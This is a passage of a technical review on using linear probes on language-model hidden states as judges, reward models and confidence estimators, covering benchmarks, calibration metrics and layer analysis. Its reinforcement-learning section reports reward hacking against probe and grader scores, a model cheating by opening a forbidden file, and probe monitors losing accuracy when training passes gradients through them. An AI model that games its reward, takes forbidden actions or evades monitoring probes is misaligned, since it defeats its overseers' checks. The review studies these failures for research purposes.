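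Human labels were the hardest to use. Girrbach and colleagues tried votes from LMArena, a website where visitors choose between the answers of two chatbots, and found the signal too weak to be useful in practice. They don't explore why, but one likely reason is that they trained on one text at a time. The answer a visitor chooses is labeled good and the other bad, even when both are good or both are poor. The Tülu labels have the same flaw, but they come from a single judge, while LMArena's come from many people with different tastes. The essay studies avoided both problems because trained raters had given each text its own score on a common scale.

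## Using hidden-state scores in place of a reward model

Developers who score large amounts of text often use a reward model instead of a prompted judge. A pointwise probe serves the same purpose and has nearly the same structure. The choice between a probe and a reward model depends mainly on how many labels are available, what kind of text needs scoring and what the scores are for.

### The same formula with fewer trainable weights

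To build a standard reward model, a developer takes a language model and replaces its unembedding matrix with a single vector of weights $w$. The model then outputs one number instead of a logit for every token. For an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$, the score is

$$r(x,y) = w \cdot h_L(x,y) + b$$

where $h_L$ is the hidden state after the last layer at the end of the answer. For a preferred answer $y^+$ and a rejected answer $y^-$, training usually minimizes

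$$-\log \sigma\bigl(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\bigr)$$

A linear probe on the last layer computes its score with the same formula as a reward model. But fine-tuning a reward model changes both $w$ and the layers that produce $h_L$, while training a probe changes only $w$ and $b$. With the layers frozen, minimizing the loss above is ordinary logistic regression on the difference between two hidden states. For Qwen3-32B, whose hidden states have 5,120 numbers, this means fitting about 5,000 weights instead of 32 billion.

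Freezing the layers limits what the score can express. Suppose a model's hidden states encode whether a speech contains jokes ($j = 1$ or $-1$) and whether the occasion is solemn ($s = 1$ or $-1$). Listeners want jokes in a wedding toast and none in a eulogy. A linear score $w_1 j + w_2 s + b$ can't rank both good speeches above both bad ones, because the scores of the two good speeches add up to $2b$, and so do those of the two bad ones. Fine-tuning can build a feature for whether the jokes suit the occasion, while a probe succeeds only if the model already has one.

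A small probe's limited flexibility can help when labels are scarce. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) argue in *Features as Rewards* that a very flexible reward model can fit a small set of preferences in many different ways, some of which fail on new texts. A small probe can fit them in fewer ways, and it reuses features that the language model learned in pretraining.

A direct comparison supports this only in part. In *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation*, Galatolo and Beloucif used 500 labelled pairs to train a linear probe and a classifier fine-tuned with LoRA, both on Qwen 3 0.6B. They compared the two on three datasets of chatbot answers. The probe was more accurate on HH-RLHF (57.7% vs. 56.5%) and UltraFeedback (62.1% vs. 57.2%), but the classifier was more accurate on Nectar (85.5% vs. 75.3%) and had a slightly higher average.

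Reward-model scores and probe scores may not be comparable across prompts. The reward model's loss depends only on the difference between two answers to the same prompt, so adding a separate constant $c(x)$ for each prompt leaves the loss unchanged. Galatolo and Beloucif trained their probes on single answers, which should reduce this problem. Even so, the probes were 5 to 15 points less accurate at classifying one answer as preferred or rejected than at choosing between two. Part of that drop is unavoidable, because a single answer provides less information than a pair. Comparability across prompts matters little for picking the best of twenty answers to one question, but more for ranking a whole dataset.

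### JudgeBreak: probes against reward models in 95 settings

*JudgeBreak*, a workshop paper from the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, makes a much broader comparison, with 95 evaluation settings that include creative writing, summaries, safety, ten languages and 33 genres. Linear probes on Qwen3-32B chose the better text 78.1% of the time on average. The best of the reward models and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which was prompted without examples, reached 70.1%.

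The probes led by 8 points on average but came first in only 43 of the 95 settings, which suggests that a few settings contribute much of the lead. Ten settings with a gap of 80 points would be enough to produce all of it. JudgeBreak reports a gap that large on creative writing that experts had rated on 14 dimensions, where the probes were right 96% of the time and the reward models only 11–15%.

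These reward models' accuracy was so far below chance that reversing their choices would make them right 85–89% of the time. They therefore separated the texts almost as well as the probes did, but scored the wrong ones higher. A handful of labels would have revealed this, and reversing the choices reduces the gap between the reward models and the probes to 7–11 points.

The same reversal on all 14 dimensions also suggests that the scores reflect one strong difference between the texts rather than 14 separate judgments. For example, if professional authors wrote most of the better texts and language models wrote most of the worse ones, a probe could do very well by recognizing who wrote them. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports that reward models systematically reward or penalize texts for resembling the style of particular language models. JudgeBreak suggests that training on human feedback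 can produce a signal that runs against experts' taste, which is compatible with this explanation.

The comparison also favours the probes because they learned from labels. JudgeBreak chooses a layer by cross-validation, which requires labelled texts from the setting being tested, while GPT-5.4 had no examples and the reward models had learned from other data. How much this helped depends on the number of labels per setting, which the paper's abstract doesn't give. The choice of layer alone made an 8-point difference on average, as much as the probes' entire lead. The best layers also differed between model architectures, so anyone who changes the judge has to search for the best layer again.

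A fairer comparison is with GPT-5.4 using a prompt optimized by DSPy, a tool that searches for prompts that work well on examples. This judge came closer to the probes' performance on some tasks, but it still performed worse than them on the hardest creative and specialized material, and its choices still depended on the order of the two texts.

Another fair comparison for hidden-state scores would be a reward model trained on the right kind of text. *From Coarse to Fine* (2026) tested how well reward models assess whether a text meets detailed writing requirements. A 7B reward model trained for writing reached a correlation of 94.6 out of 100, compared with 75.4 and 82.5 for two general reward models of about the same size. Qwen2.5-72B reached 93.6 by prompting alone, and human raters reached 95.7. The general reward models' poor results on writing are therefore due more to their training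 data than to the method itself. JudgeBreak likewise attributes part of its probes' lead to a mismatch between training data and the text being judged. On specialized material such as academic reviews and advertising copy, its probes reached 85% and the competing methods 57%.

A reward model may learn little about style from general preference data. In a test of writing preferences, *Beyond Correctness* (2025) removed differences in grammar, factual accuracy and length between the texts in each pair. Standard reward models then chose the preferred text only 52.7% of the time, a drop of 42 points. A probe trained on ordinary preferences could have the same weakness, since it could also rely on those differences.

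### When raters disagree

Better methods can't remove disagreement among the people who supply the labels. JudgeBreak found that every method levelled off at about 57% on two sources of preferences: PRISM, which collects the preferences of people from many countries, and a set of creativity criteria from Chatbot Arena (later LMArena, now Arena).

It is tempting to treat the rate at which raters agree with each other as the highest possible accuracy. Galatolo and Beloucif do this for HH-RLHF, where two raters agree about 63% of the time and the probes reached 57–62%. But the true ceiling can be higher. Let $p$ be the share of raters who prefer the more popular answer in a pair. Two randomly chosen raters agree with probability

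$$p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

while a method that always picks the more popular answer agrees with a random rater with probability $p$. This is larger whenever $p$ lies between 0.5 and 1. If $p$ is the same for every pair, 63% agreement means that $p$ is about 0.755, so the ceiling is 75.5%. If raters are unanimous on 26% of the pairs and evenly split on the rest, the ceiling is only 63%. Real data probably lie somewhere between, so the probes on HH-RLHF may still have room to improve.

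By the same calculation, a ceiling of 57% would require two raters to agree on only 51–57% of pairs, which is close to chance. The methods may also plateau because each fits a single score to people with different tastes. When Galatolo and Beloucif grouped the PRISM conversations by the raters' location and age, their probes did about as well as on ordinary preference data. Training a probe for each group takes little compute compared with fine-tuning a reward model for each.

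The choice of model may also matter. In pretrained models, the hidden states of preferred and rejected PRISM answers had clearly different averages. After the usual instruction and preference training, the difference was much smaller or absent. Galatolo and Beloucif conclude that a model trained on one population's preferences is a poor judge for another.

### Selecting and labelling training data

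Filtering training data is a practical test of a score, because a good score should select data that produces a better model. Lai and colleagues used LAGER, which combines the score logits of all layers, to choose 10% of about 52,000 instruction-answer pairs. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on this selection and on several others of the same size. GPT-4o-mini then compared each model's answers to 805 prompts with those of an older GPT-4 model. The win rates are corrected for length, since judges tend to favour long answers.

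| Training data | Win rate | Average answer length |
|---|---|---|
| All instructions | 7.73% | 1,070 |
| Longest instructions | 6.92% | 946 |
| Highest prompted score | 9.42% | 1,206 |
| SuperFiltering, a purpose-built filter | 10.69% | 1,367 |
| Highest expected score | 11.50% | 1,282 |
| Highest untuned LAGER score | 11.77% | 1,325 |
| Longest answers | 11.82% | 1,506 |
| Highest tuned LAGER score | 12.65% | 1,248 |

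Tuned LAGER came first, but it beat choosing the longest answers by only 0.83 points, or about 7 of the 805 prompts, and beat the expected score by about 9 prompts. At win rates near 12%, the margin of error is roughly 2 points either way, not counting differences between training runs. The results are good evidence that careful selection beats using all the data, but weak evidence that the extra layers improve the selection. LAGER's model did win without writing especially long answers, which counts in its favour.

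Li and colleagues also report gains from fine-tuning on reasoning data filtered with INSPECTOR, whose probes imitate DeepSeek-V3's scores.

Probes trained on a small number of human labels can also be used to label more data. Galatolo and Beloucif trained a probe on 500 labelled pairs, used it to label up to 50,000 more, and then trained a model on those pairs. The next table compares the accuracy of such probes with that of the same models when prompted to choose the better answer.

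| Model | HH-RLHF: prompted | Probe | Nectar: prompted | Probe | UltraFeedback: prompted | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 49.6% | 57.7% | 49.8% | 75.3% | 50.2% | 62.1% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 48.7% | 61.5% | 66.7% | 79.0% | 54.4% | 60.2% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 51.2% | 58.2% | 85.0% | 77.7% | 63.4% | 62.6% |

The probe helps most with the smallest model, which is useless as a prompted judge. With Gemma 3 4B, prompting already works better than the probe on Nectar and about as well on UltraFeedback, without using any labels. GPT-4 supplied the preferences in both datasets. On HH-RLHF, where people chose between the answers, even a prompted 14B model did no better than chance.

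To test how useful the extra labels were, Galatolo and Beloucif trained five models on HH-RLHF with DPO, a common method for training a model directly on preference pairs. A model judge then compared the results. Training on the probe's labels beat training directly on the 500 human labels for four of the five models, and beat training directly on 1,000 human labels for four of the five as well. Direct training on 2,500 human labels beat the probe's labels for all five models. Using the probe to spread 500 human labels was therefore about as effective as training directly on 1,000 to 2,500.

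The paper also makes the stronger claim that its method can compete with training on 50 to 100 times as many labels. This claim rests largely on results from another training method, IPO. With IPO, models trained on the probe's labels beat models trained on the original labels in 8 of 15 comparisons, but on Nectar and UltraFeedback they lost all ten comparisons with models trained on random labels. IPO was therefore probably damaging the models in these runs, and noisier labels may have done less damage. In a small test, however, human raters strongly preferred the IPO version of Llama 3.2 3B trained on the probe's labels, whereas the model judge had preferred the alternatives.

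### Training a model to raise the score

Errors in a score matter much more in reinforcement learning than in choosing among finished texts. In reinforcement learning, the model writes texts, receives a score for each, and becomes more likely to write the kind that scored well. After many rounds, this may lead to reward hacking, where the model has learned to produce whatever raises the score, including features that raise the probe's score without improving the text.

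In a Stanford student project, *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*, Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026) used the same probe to choose among a model's solutions and as a reward for training. The model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, solved Countdown puzzles, in which the solver combines given numbers into an equation that reaches a target. A probe on its hidden states recognized correct solutions with an AUC of 0.98. Using the probe to choose among 16 solutions raised accuracy from 54.9% to 67.0%. Using it as the reward lowered accuracy by 25 points from one starting model and by 22 from another, because training favoured stylistic patterns that had merely accompanied correct solutions. They tested the probe as a reward only on this very small model.

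Conventional reward models can fail in the same way. *Reward Under Attack* examines models that grade mathematical reasoning step by step. A model trained to earn high grades from them scored almost perfectly while solving less than 4% of the problems.

A probe has an additional weakness if it reads the hidden states of the model in training. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, separate two ways in which training can change such a score. In simplified form, for a probe $g$ and the probability $\pi(y)$ that the model writes text $y$, the gradient of the average score is

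$$\nabla\,\mathbb{E}[g(h)] = \mathbb{E}\bigl[g(h)\,\nabla \log \pi(y)\bigr] + \mathbb{E}\bigl[\nabla g(h)\bigr]$$

The first term changes which texts the model writes. The second changes the hidden states the model computes for a given text, so the score can rise while the text stays the same. Shifting every hidden state in the direction of $w$ is enough to raise a linear probe's score. Developers can remove the second term by blocking gradients through the score or taking the score from a frozen copy of the model.

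Fel and colleagues tested these options on a Countdown task in which Qwen3.5-9B could cheat by opening a forbidden file. They subtracted a probe's score for cheating from the reward, and every version of this penalty nearly eliminated the cheating. But when gradients passed through the score, the original probe's accuracy at recognizing forbidden actions fell from 0.98 to 0.57, close to chance. With the other versions, it stayed at 0.87–0.90. A newly trained linear probe reached 0.97–0.98 in every case, so the information was still in the hidden states but no longer lay along the old probe's direction. Anyone who trains a model by passing gradients through a quality probe would need new labels to retrain the probe.

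Prasad and colleagues trained Gemma 3 12B to correct its own false statements, using probes on a frozen copy of the model to judge each correction. A prompted judge checked that the text was readable and on topic. The complete system, which also used probes to find doubtful claims and to choose among 32 corrections, reduced false claims by 58%. Only 10 of those 58 points came from the model making fewer errors in its first drafts.

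The model did not seem to exploit the probes during training. The probes still picked out good corrections afterward, and the model made about as many factual claims as before. However, Gemini 2.5 Pro both supplied the training labels and evaluated the results, so the evaluation could miss errors that the probes had learned from Gemini's labels.

A frozen copy keeps a text's hidden states fixed, but the model can still find texts that score well for the wrong reasons. Fel and colleagues trained Mistral 7B with a harmfulness score from a frozen copy as the only reward. Its average harmfulness on one benchmark fell from 0.70 to 0.01, but the share of safe requests it answered also fell, from 98% to 80%, and from 91% to 67% on requests not used to choose the final version. Passing gradients through a regularly refitted probe instead kept both shares at their original level, but harmfulness fell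 only to 0.16 and the original probe became much less reliable.

None of these experiments rewarded writing quality, which has no answer key to expose a failure. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) tested judges that write out their verdicts. Judges that reasoned before choosing between creative texts did better on fixed tests than judges that answered directly, but worse as a training signal. A trained judge that answered directly evaluated the resulting models, and it may have favoured those trained by judges like itself. Still, accuracy on a fixed set of pairs, which JudgeBreak measures, is a poor guide to how well a probe would work as a reward.

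### Access, cost and explanations

A probe requires access to the judge's hidden states, so only the owner of a closed model can use one on it. Lai and colleagues recommend the expected score when a provider returns only the final logits, and the prompted score when it returns only text. JudgeBreak's probes on an open 32B model beat GPT-5.4 on average, but only OpenAI could test a probe on GPT-5.4 itself.

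When the weights are available, running the model takes the most computation. Galatolo and Beloucif trained each probe in under a minute on one graphics processor. Labelling a large dataset then added about 70% to the preference training time, although reusing the hidden states already computed during training could remove nearly all of that extra time. Prasad and colleagues spent about $3,800 on computing rewards for 300 training steps and estimate that using Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search instead would have cost about $344,000.

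That 90-fold saving is relative to an expensive judge that searches the web. A reward model also scores a text in one run, so it needs about as much compute as a probe on a model of the same size, and a small reward model needs less than a probe on a large judge. A probe saves the most when the judge wrote the text being scored, because its hidden states have already been computed. In reinforcement learning, using a frozen copy as a precaution gives up this saving and requires a second model in memory.

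Pointwise scoring also takes less compute during training than pairwise comparison. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) rewards each answer by how often a pairwise judge prefers it to the others in its group, and reports that this takes far more compute.

A probe also gives no reasons for its score. *Rewarding Creativity* (2026) makes the same criticism of reward models for stories, which output a score or a preference without explaining why one story is better. Separate probes for coherence, originality and style would show which of these a text scores poorly on, but not which sentence is at fault. A prompted judge can supply a written explanation, but it would be explaining its own verdict, which could contradict the probe's score.

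## Estimating how likely a verdict is to be right

A probe can also predict whether the judge's verdict is correct, without changing the verdict. Its training labels then record whether the judge was right, not which text was better. Someone running an evaluation can then accept the verdicts that are probably right and have a person or a stronger judge check the rest.

### Measuring calibration

A well-calibrated judge is right on about nine out of ten verdicts it gives with 90% confidence, and on about six out of ten it gives with 60% confidence. If a judge gives ten verdicts with 90% confidence and only seven are right, its confidence is 20 percentage points too high.

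The most common measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts the verdicts into bins by confidence, takes the gap in each bin between the average confidence and the share of right verdicts, and averages the gaps:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{n_m}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}_m - \text{conf}_m\bigr|$$

where $n_m$ of the $n$ verdicts fall in bin $m$. The ten verdicts above all fall in one bin, so the ECE is 0.20. With real data, the result depends on how wide the bins are.

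The Kuiper statistic needs no bins. It orders the verdicts from least to most confident and keeps a running sum,

$$C_k = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j\,(y_j - c_j)$$

where $c_j$ is the confidence, $y_j$ is 1 if the verdict is right and 0 if it is wrong, and $w_j$ is a weight. The statistic is the distance between the highest and lowest values of the sum, which starts at zero. A run of overconfident verdicts pulls the sum down, and a run of underconfident ones pushes it up. Setting $w_j = c_j$ makes errors at high confidence count more. With these weights, and counting the tied verdicts as one step, the ten verdicts take the sum from 0 to −0.18, so the statistic is 0.18.

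The Brier score is the average of $(c_j - y_j)^2$. For a group of verdicts with the same confidence $c$, of which a share $p$ is right, it equals

$$(c-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

For the ten verdicts this is 0.04 + 0.21 = 0.25. It is lowest when $c = p$, so training a probe to minimize it pushes the probe toward calibration.

A low ECE doesn't mean that the confidence is useful. If seven of ten verdicts are right, a confidence of 70% for all ten has an ECE of zero but doesn't distinguish the right verdicts from the wrong ones. An estimate that gives the seven right verdicts 80% and the three wrong ones 40% separates them perfectly, yet its ECE is 0.26. The second estimate does have the better (lower) Brier score, 0.08 compared with 0.21 for the constant. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) gives more weight to the Brier score than to ECE for this reason.

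### A probe for judges that reason

The probabilities of the verdict tokens are often a poor guide to whether a judge is right. *VERDI*, by Qi, Dantsev and Sun (2026), reports that they exceed 0.999 when judges answer in a structured format. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) compared token probabilities with probabilities the model was asked to write down, using 490 pairs of answers. Where the token probability of the first answer averaged 98%, that answer was better only 61% of the time. The written probabilities were closer to the actual rate. Where they averaged 88%, the first answer was better 76% of the time.

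*Calibrating LLM Judges* (Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) trains probes to estimate confidence for judges that write out their reasoning before choosing between two answers. The probe reads the last token's hidden state at a layer that is near the middle in most of the models. It is a linear regression trained with the Brier score, and its output is limited to between 0 and 1 to give the confidence.

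The prompt instructs the judge to state any uncertainty in its reasoning, so the probe can use these written doubts as well as any information that isn't in the text. The study has no control to separate the two, such as a classifier that reads only the text. Written reasoning can be informative without hidden states. VERDI uses it alone to compute a confidence score, which distinguished right verdicts from wrong ones with an AUC of 0.72 to 0.91 for GPT-4.1-mini.

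Radharapu and colleagues tested eight judges: Llama 8B, Llama 70B and Qwen 32B, a version of each fine-tuned for judging, and two models that use only part of their weights for each token, Llama Scout and GPT-OSS 20B. They trained each probe on 2,000 examples from each of the two parts of Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE). PPE Correctness pairs a right answer with a wrong one in maths, science, coding, general knowledge and instruction following, and PPE Preference contains people's choices between chatbot answers.

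The probe was compared with the confidence from 0 to 100 that the judge states when asked, and with agreement over ten sampled verdicts, meaning the share that went to the most common choice. The table gives the ECE for the three judges without special training. The last column, calculated from the judges' accuracies, gives the ECE of a constant confidence equal to the judge's average accuracy on the training data (about 57% for Llama 8B, 66% for Llama 70B and 72% for Qwen 32B, counting the five subjects in PPE Correctness equally).

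| Judge | Test data | Accuracy | Stated | Agreement | Probe | Constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | PPE Correctness | 56% | 0.174 | 0.154 | 0.075 | 0.01 |
| | PPE Preference | 58% | 0.166 | 0.143 | 0.093 | 0.01 |
| | JudgeBench | 55% | 0.188 | 0.171 | 0.119 | 0.02 |
| | RewardBench | 74% | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.145 | 0.17 |
| Llama 70B | PPE Correctness | 65% | 0.131 | 0.202 | 0.025 | 0.00 |
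| | PPE Preference | 66% | 0.121 | 0.223 | 0.047 | 0.00 |
| | JudgeBench | 64% | 0.145 | 0.224 | 0.077 | 0.01 |
| | RewardBench | 89% | 0.045 | 0.041 | 0.067 | 0.23 |
| Qwen 32B | PPE Correctness | 78% | 0.108 | 0.137 | 0.028 | 0.05 |
| | PPE Preference | 67% | 0.194 | 0.065 | 0.077 | 0.05 |
| | JudgeBench | 80% | 0.107 | 0.198 | 0.059 | 0.07 |
| | RewardBench | 94% | 0.027 | 0.035 | 0.106 | 0.21 |

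For Llama 70B on PPE Correctness, the probe has an ECE of 0.025, compared with 0.131 for stated confidence. The probe needs one run of the judge, which takes about a tenth of the compute of sampling ten verdicts and measuring their agreement. It has a lower ECE than both stated confidence and agreement on PPE and JudgeBench, except on PPE Preference with Qwen 32B, where agreement does slightly better.

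On RewardBench the probe comes last for all three judges. For Llama 8B, its ECE is 0.145, nearly four times that of stated confidence.

### Why the probe failed on RewardBench

Radharapu and colleagues explain that the probe's estimates are cautious and that RewardBench is easy. Judges are generally overconfident, but they are usually right on this benchmark, so their high confidence matches their accuracy.

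Llama 8B seems to have stated about the same confidence on all three benchmarks. If it was overconfident throughout on JudgeBench and PPE Correctness, its average stated confidence was about 74% on both. On RewardBench, where its accuracy was 74%, its average stated confidence was between 71% and 78%.

"Cautious" is a less convincing description of the probe, because its average confidence on PPE was close to the judges' accuracy. The probe may have learned how often the judge is wrong on PPE and applied that error rate elsewhere. Afrin and Shihab prove that the calibration error is at least as large as the gap between accuracy and average confidence, so the probe for Llama 8B must have had an average confidence of at least 60% on RewardBench. If it was underconfident throughout, its average confidence was exactly 60%, only 3 points above the judge's accuracy in training, although the judge's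 accuracy had risen by 17 points. GPT-OSS 20B shows the same pattern, with a rise of about 4 points in confidence and 23 in accuracy.

For Llama 70B, the probe learned more than an overall error rate. By the same calculation, its average confidence on RewardBench was at least 82%, well above the 66% accuracy in training. A second set of results for this judge has a higher ECE of 0.120, which still implies an average of at least 77%.

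A probe could also have learned a separate error rate for each subject. Qwen 32B was right on 96% of the maths pairs in PPE and 67% of the coding pairs, and the probe's average confidence was at least 92% on maths and at most 71% on coding. Recognizing the subject would be enough for the probe to produce this difference in confidence. Ruling that out would require checking whether the probe separates right from wrong verdicts within a subject.

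A benchmark much harder than the training data would help distinguish between the explanations. A cautious probe would still give low estimates there, while one that had learned the training error rate would be overconfident. None of the eight judges did much worse on JudgeBench than on PPE, so the published tests don't show which explanation is right.

The training loss matters too. With cross-entropy, the usual loss for a classifier, the probe for Llama 70B improved from 0.120 to 0.065 on RewardBench but worsened from 0.062 to 0.218 on JudgeBench. Both losses reward calibration in theory, but this probe has about 8,000 weights and only 4,000 training examples, so cross-entropy probably made it overconfident. The failure on RewardBench is therefore partly due to the loss, but switching to cross-entropy brings back overconfidence on JudgeBench, the harder benchmark.

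### Calibration without a probe

The constant in the table has a lower ECE than the probe for both Llama models on every test set except RewardBench, even though it gives every verdict the same confidence. Much of the probe's advantage over stated confidence could come from getting the average right, which requires labels but not hidden states. Neither stated confidence nor agreement used the 4,000 labels that the probe learned from.

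A fairer baseline would rescale the stated confidence with the same labels. In temperature scaling, one number $T$ does this:

$$c' = \sigma\!\left(\frac{1}{T}\log\frac{c}{1-c}\right)$$

With $T = 2.6$, a confidence of 90% becomes 70%, which would correct the confidence of the ten verdicts in the first example. The ranking of verdicts by confidence stays the same.

Rescaling has the same weakness as the probe when the data change. Afrin and Shihab fitted such corrections to the stated confidence of 13 judges on one kind of task and applied them to another, across eight kinds. Two-parameter corrections fitted on the old task did harm in 34% of transfers, compared with 9% for temperature scaling fitted on 16 labels from the new task. A small sample from the actual task would probably help correct a probe's average confidence in the same way.

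*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) shows that a probe can improve calibration without improving ranking. A model predicted the outcome of events, and the probe estimated whether each prediction would come true. The probe ranked the predictions no better than the model's stated confidence did (AUC 0.756 versus 0.758), but its calibration error was lower (ECE 0.044 versus 0.093). It was also better calibrated on news sources outside its training data, though its advantage was smaller on one of them (ECE 0.064 versus 0.089).

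Radharapu's probes were also only slightly better than stated confidence at ranking right verdicts above wrong ones. On JudgeBench, the AUC was 0.52 for Llama 8B, close to chance. For Llama 70B it was 0.58 for both the probe and stated confidence, and for Qwen 32B it was 0.71 for the probe and 0.69 for stated confidence. For GPT-OSS 20B the probe did worse, at 0.62 compared with 0.64.

### Finding the wrong verdicts

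Whether hidden states help with ranking depends on how good the judge's own probabilities are. In *Auditing the Judge*, three models solved maths problems and then answered YES or NO when asked whether their solution was correct. A small neural network (the probe), trained on the outputs of 32 attention heads at the position of that answer, predicted whether the solution was correct. The baseline was the model's probability of YES. The table gives the AUC of both, the AUC of a probe trained on the other dataset, and the share of wrong solutions found by reviewing the 5% of solutions with the lowest scores.

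| Judge | Data | AUC: "yes" | Probe | Probe from other dataset | Errors found: "yes" | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | GSM8K | 0.848 | 0.879 | 0.808 | 26% | 49% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | GSM8K | 0.873 | 0.858 | 0.819 | 31% | 40% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | GSM8K | 0.697 | 0.813 | 0.757 | 12% | 23% |
| Gemma 3 12B | MATH | 0.822 | 0.914 | 0.808 | 20% | 25% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | MATH | 0.848 | 0.888 | 0.763 | 16% | 17% |
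| Llama 3.1 8B | MATH | 0.696 | 0.865 | 0.595 | 8% | 10% |

For Qwen on GSM8K, the probe has a slightly lower AUC but finds more of the errors. The AUC measures the whole ranking, while a reviewer with little time checks only the lowest-ranked solutions. The gain for Llama on MATH looks small because almost half of its solutions were wrong, so even a perfect ranking would find only about 10% of the errors in a 5% review. Nearly every solution the probe selected was wrong, compared with about 80% of those selected by the probability of YES.

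When trained on the other dataset, the probe did worse than the probability of YES in five of six cases. The two datasets also differed in the numerical precision of the model's weights and the maximum length of its answers, so the change of problems may not be the only cause.

A judge that rejects a wrong solution is right, so the probability that a verdict is correct differs from the probability that the solution is correct. Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026), in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, measured the two separately for models judging computer programs. No predictor of verdict correctness worked reliably when they changed the benchmark. Predictors of program correctness transferred better, largely because they detected difficult problems. They were less good at ranking solutions to the same problem.

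One kind of probe transferred better when only the programming language changed. Campos and colleagues looked for the part of the hidden state that switches the verdict when copied from one run to another, and trained a probe on only that part. For Qwen3-Coder-30B, the probe's AUC was 0.11 higher than that of the verdict's probability in the original language and 0.09 higher in a new one. For the other model, gpt-oss-20b, no method was clearly better than the others.

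For pairs of ordinary texts, Mukherjee and Sitaram measured how well different confidence measures select the cases a judge should decide. Their score is higher when accuracy rises as the judge skips the cases with the lowest confidence. On the adversarial pairs of LLMBar, a probe's confidence scored 0.822, while the margin between the judge's probabilities scored 0.431. The difference was only 0.004 on Chatbot Arena, and the probe did slightly worse on JudgeBench and HH-RLHF. Because the probe makes its own choice between the texts, part of its gain on LLMBar may come from better choices rather than better confidence estimates.

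### Passing doubtful verdicts on

Suppose a judge gives 1,000 verdicts and 800 are right. People can check any 200 of the 1,000, and they correct every error they see. If they choose the 200 at random, they correct about 40 errors, which raises accuracy from 80% to about 84%. If they check the 200 least confident verdicts instead, and half of those are wrong, they correct 100 errors and accuracy rises to 90%. Random checking would give about 4 points of that 10-point gain, and using confidence to choose which verdicts to check adds the other 6.

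When the number of checks is fixed, only the ranking of verdicts by confidence determines which ones are checked, so better calibration alone doesn't improve the selection. Calibration matters when the number of checks can vary. If an undetected error is ten times as bad as an extra check, every verdict that is less than 90% likely to be right is worth checking. A judge that assigns 90% confidence to verdicts that are right 70% of the time would let through many that should be checked.

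The 200 doubtful verdicts could instead go to a stronger judge. If it gets 90% of them right, total accuracy is 88%. If the same cases are hard for it too and it gets only 60% right, total accuracy is 82%, which is lower than people would achieve by checking verdicts at random. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) reports an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges, so together they provide about as much information as 3.5 independent judges.

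The first judge never passes its high-confidence errors to a second judge, which might not catch them anyway. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined 83 confident errors by JEV, a cheap commercial judge that returns probabilities without any text. On 82 of them, the median verdict of three stronger language models matched JEV's wrong answer.

A judge can send the pairs on which its verdicts are least confident to a stronger model. The largest tests of this method measure confidence with output probabilities, but a probe's confidence could be used instead. In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) had JEV judge 1,610 pairs and sent the 31% with the least confident verdicts to GPT-6. The combination was 0.9 points more accurate than GPT-6 alone and cost 41% as much. On JudgeBench, where JEV is much weaker than GPT-6, it had to send 65% of the pairs to GPT-6. *To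 Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) reports gains of 1.5 to 5 points over sending the same number of cases at random, but its small first judge had to send 80% of the LLMBar pairs to come within a point of the stronger judge's accuracy, which eliminated most of the savings.

The cut-off for passing a verdict on has to come from labelled examples of the same task. Choosing the cut-off that looked best on about 100 labels gave JEV and GPT-6 a 45% risk of losing more than two points of accuracy. Allowing for the margin of error in those labels reduced the risk to about 5%.

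A verdict on text quality may also be uncertain because readers disagree, in which case one more person's opinion does little to resolve it. *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels* (Lail, 2026) separated this disagreement from uncertainty that comes from the judge itself, using sentence pairs that each had labels from 100 people. Sending people the cases with the most uncertainty from the judge removed 83% more error than sending those with the highest total uncertainty. A much simpler rule, choosing the cases with the fewest human labels so far, did almost as well.

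## Where the judgment forms and whether the model uses what a probe reads

To find out whether a judge uses the information a probe reads, researchers can read the judgment at every layer to see where it appears, and change the hidden states while the judge runs to see whether the verdict changes.

### Which layers agree best with people

Lai and colleagues, whose LAGER method adds up the score logits of all layers, also computed an expected score from each layer separately. In Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, both with 32 layers, agreement with human ratings was highest at about layers 20 to 30 and dropped at the top. The hidden states changed quickly in the bottom layers, stayed similar over a long stretch of middle and upper layers, and changed sharply again at the top. Lai and colleagues think the top layer is specialized for predicting the next token and loses finer information about quality.

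Maiya and colleagues trained probes at every layer of several Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models, using the human preferences in MT-Bench. Probes trained with labels improved smoothly from layer to layer, levelled off 40–50% of the way through the model (layers 13 to 16 of 32), and stayed equally good up to the last layer. Probes trained without labels started at an F1 of about 0.5, then jumped to about 0.8 somewhere in the first half of the model. The jump came earlier in the larger models of a family.

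*Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also found a broad plateau, this time in the late layers of Qwen3-1.7B. Its probes checked answers to science questions against rubrics. Averaging the last four layers raised F1 only from 0.834 to 0.839.

*JudgeBreak* gained 8 points by choosing the layer, and the gain held up across six models. This is compatible with a plateau if the gain is measured against layers before the plateau. JudgeBreak also covers much more varied text than MT-Bench, and the best layer may depend on the kind of text. For a new judge, the last layer is a reasonable starting point, and searching the second half of the model is worthwhile if there are enough labels to compare layers reliably.

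### Why the unembedding matrix and a probe give different profiles

LAGER reads every layer with the same fixed weights, which suit the last layer, whereas a probe gets new weights for each layer. The two methods can therefore find a judgment at different layers, even in the same model.

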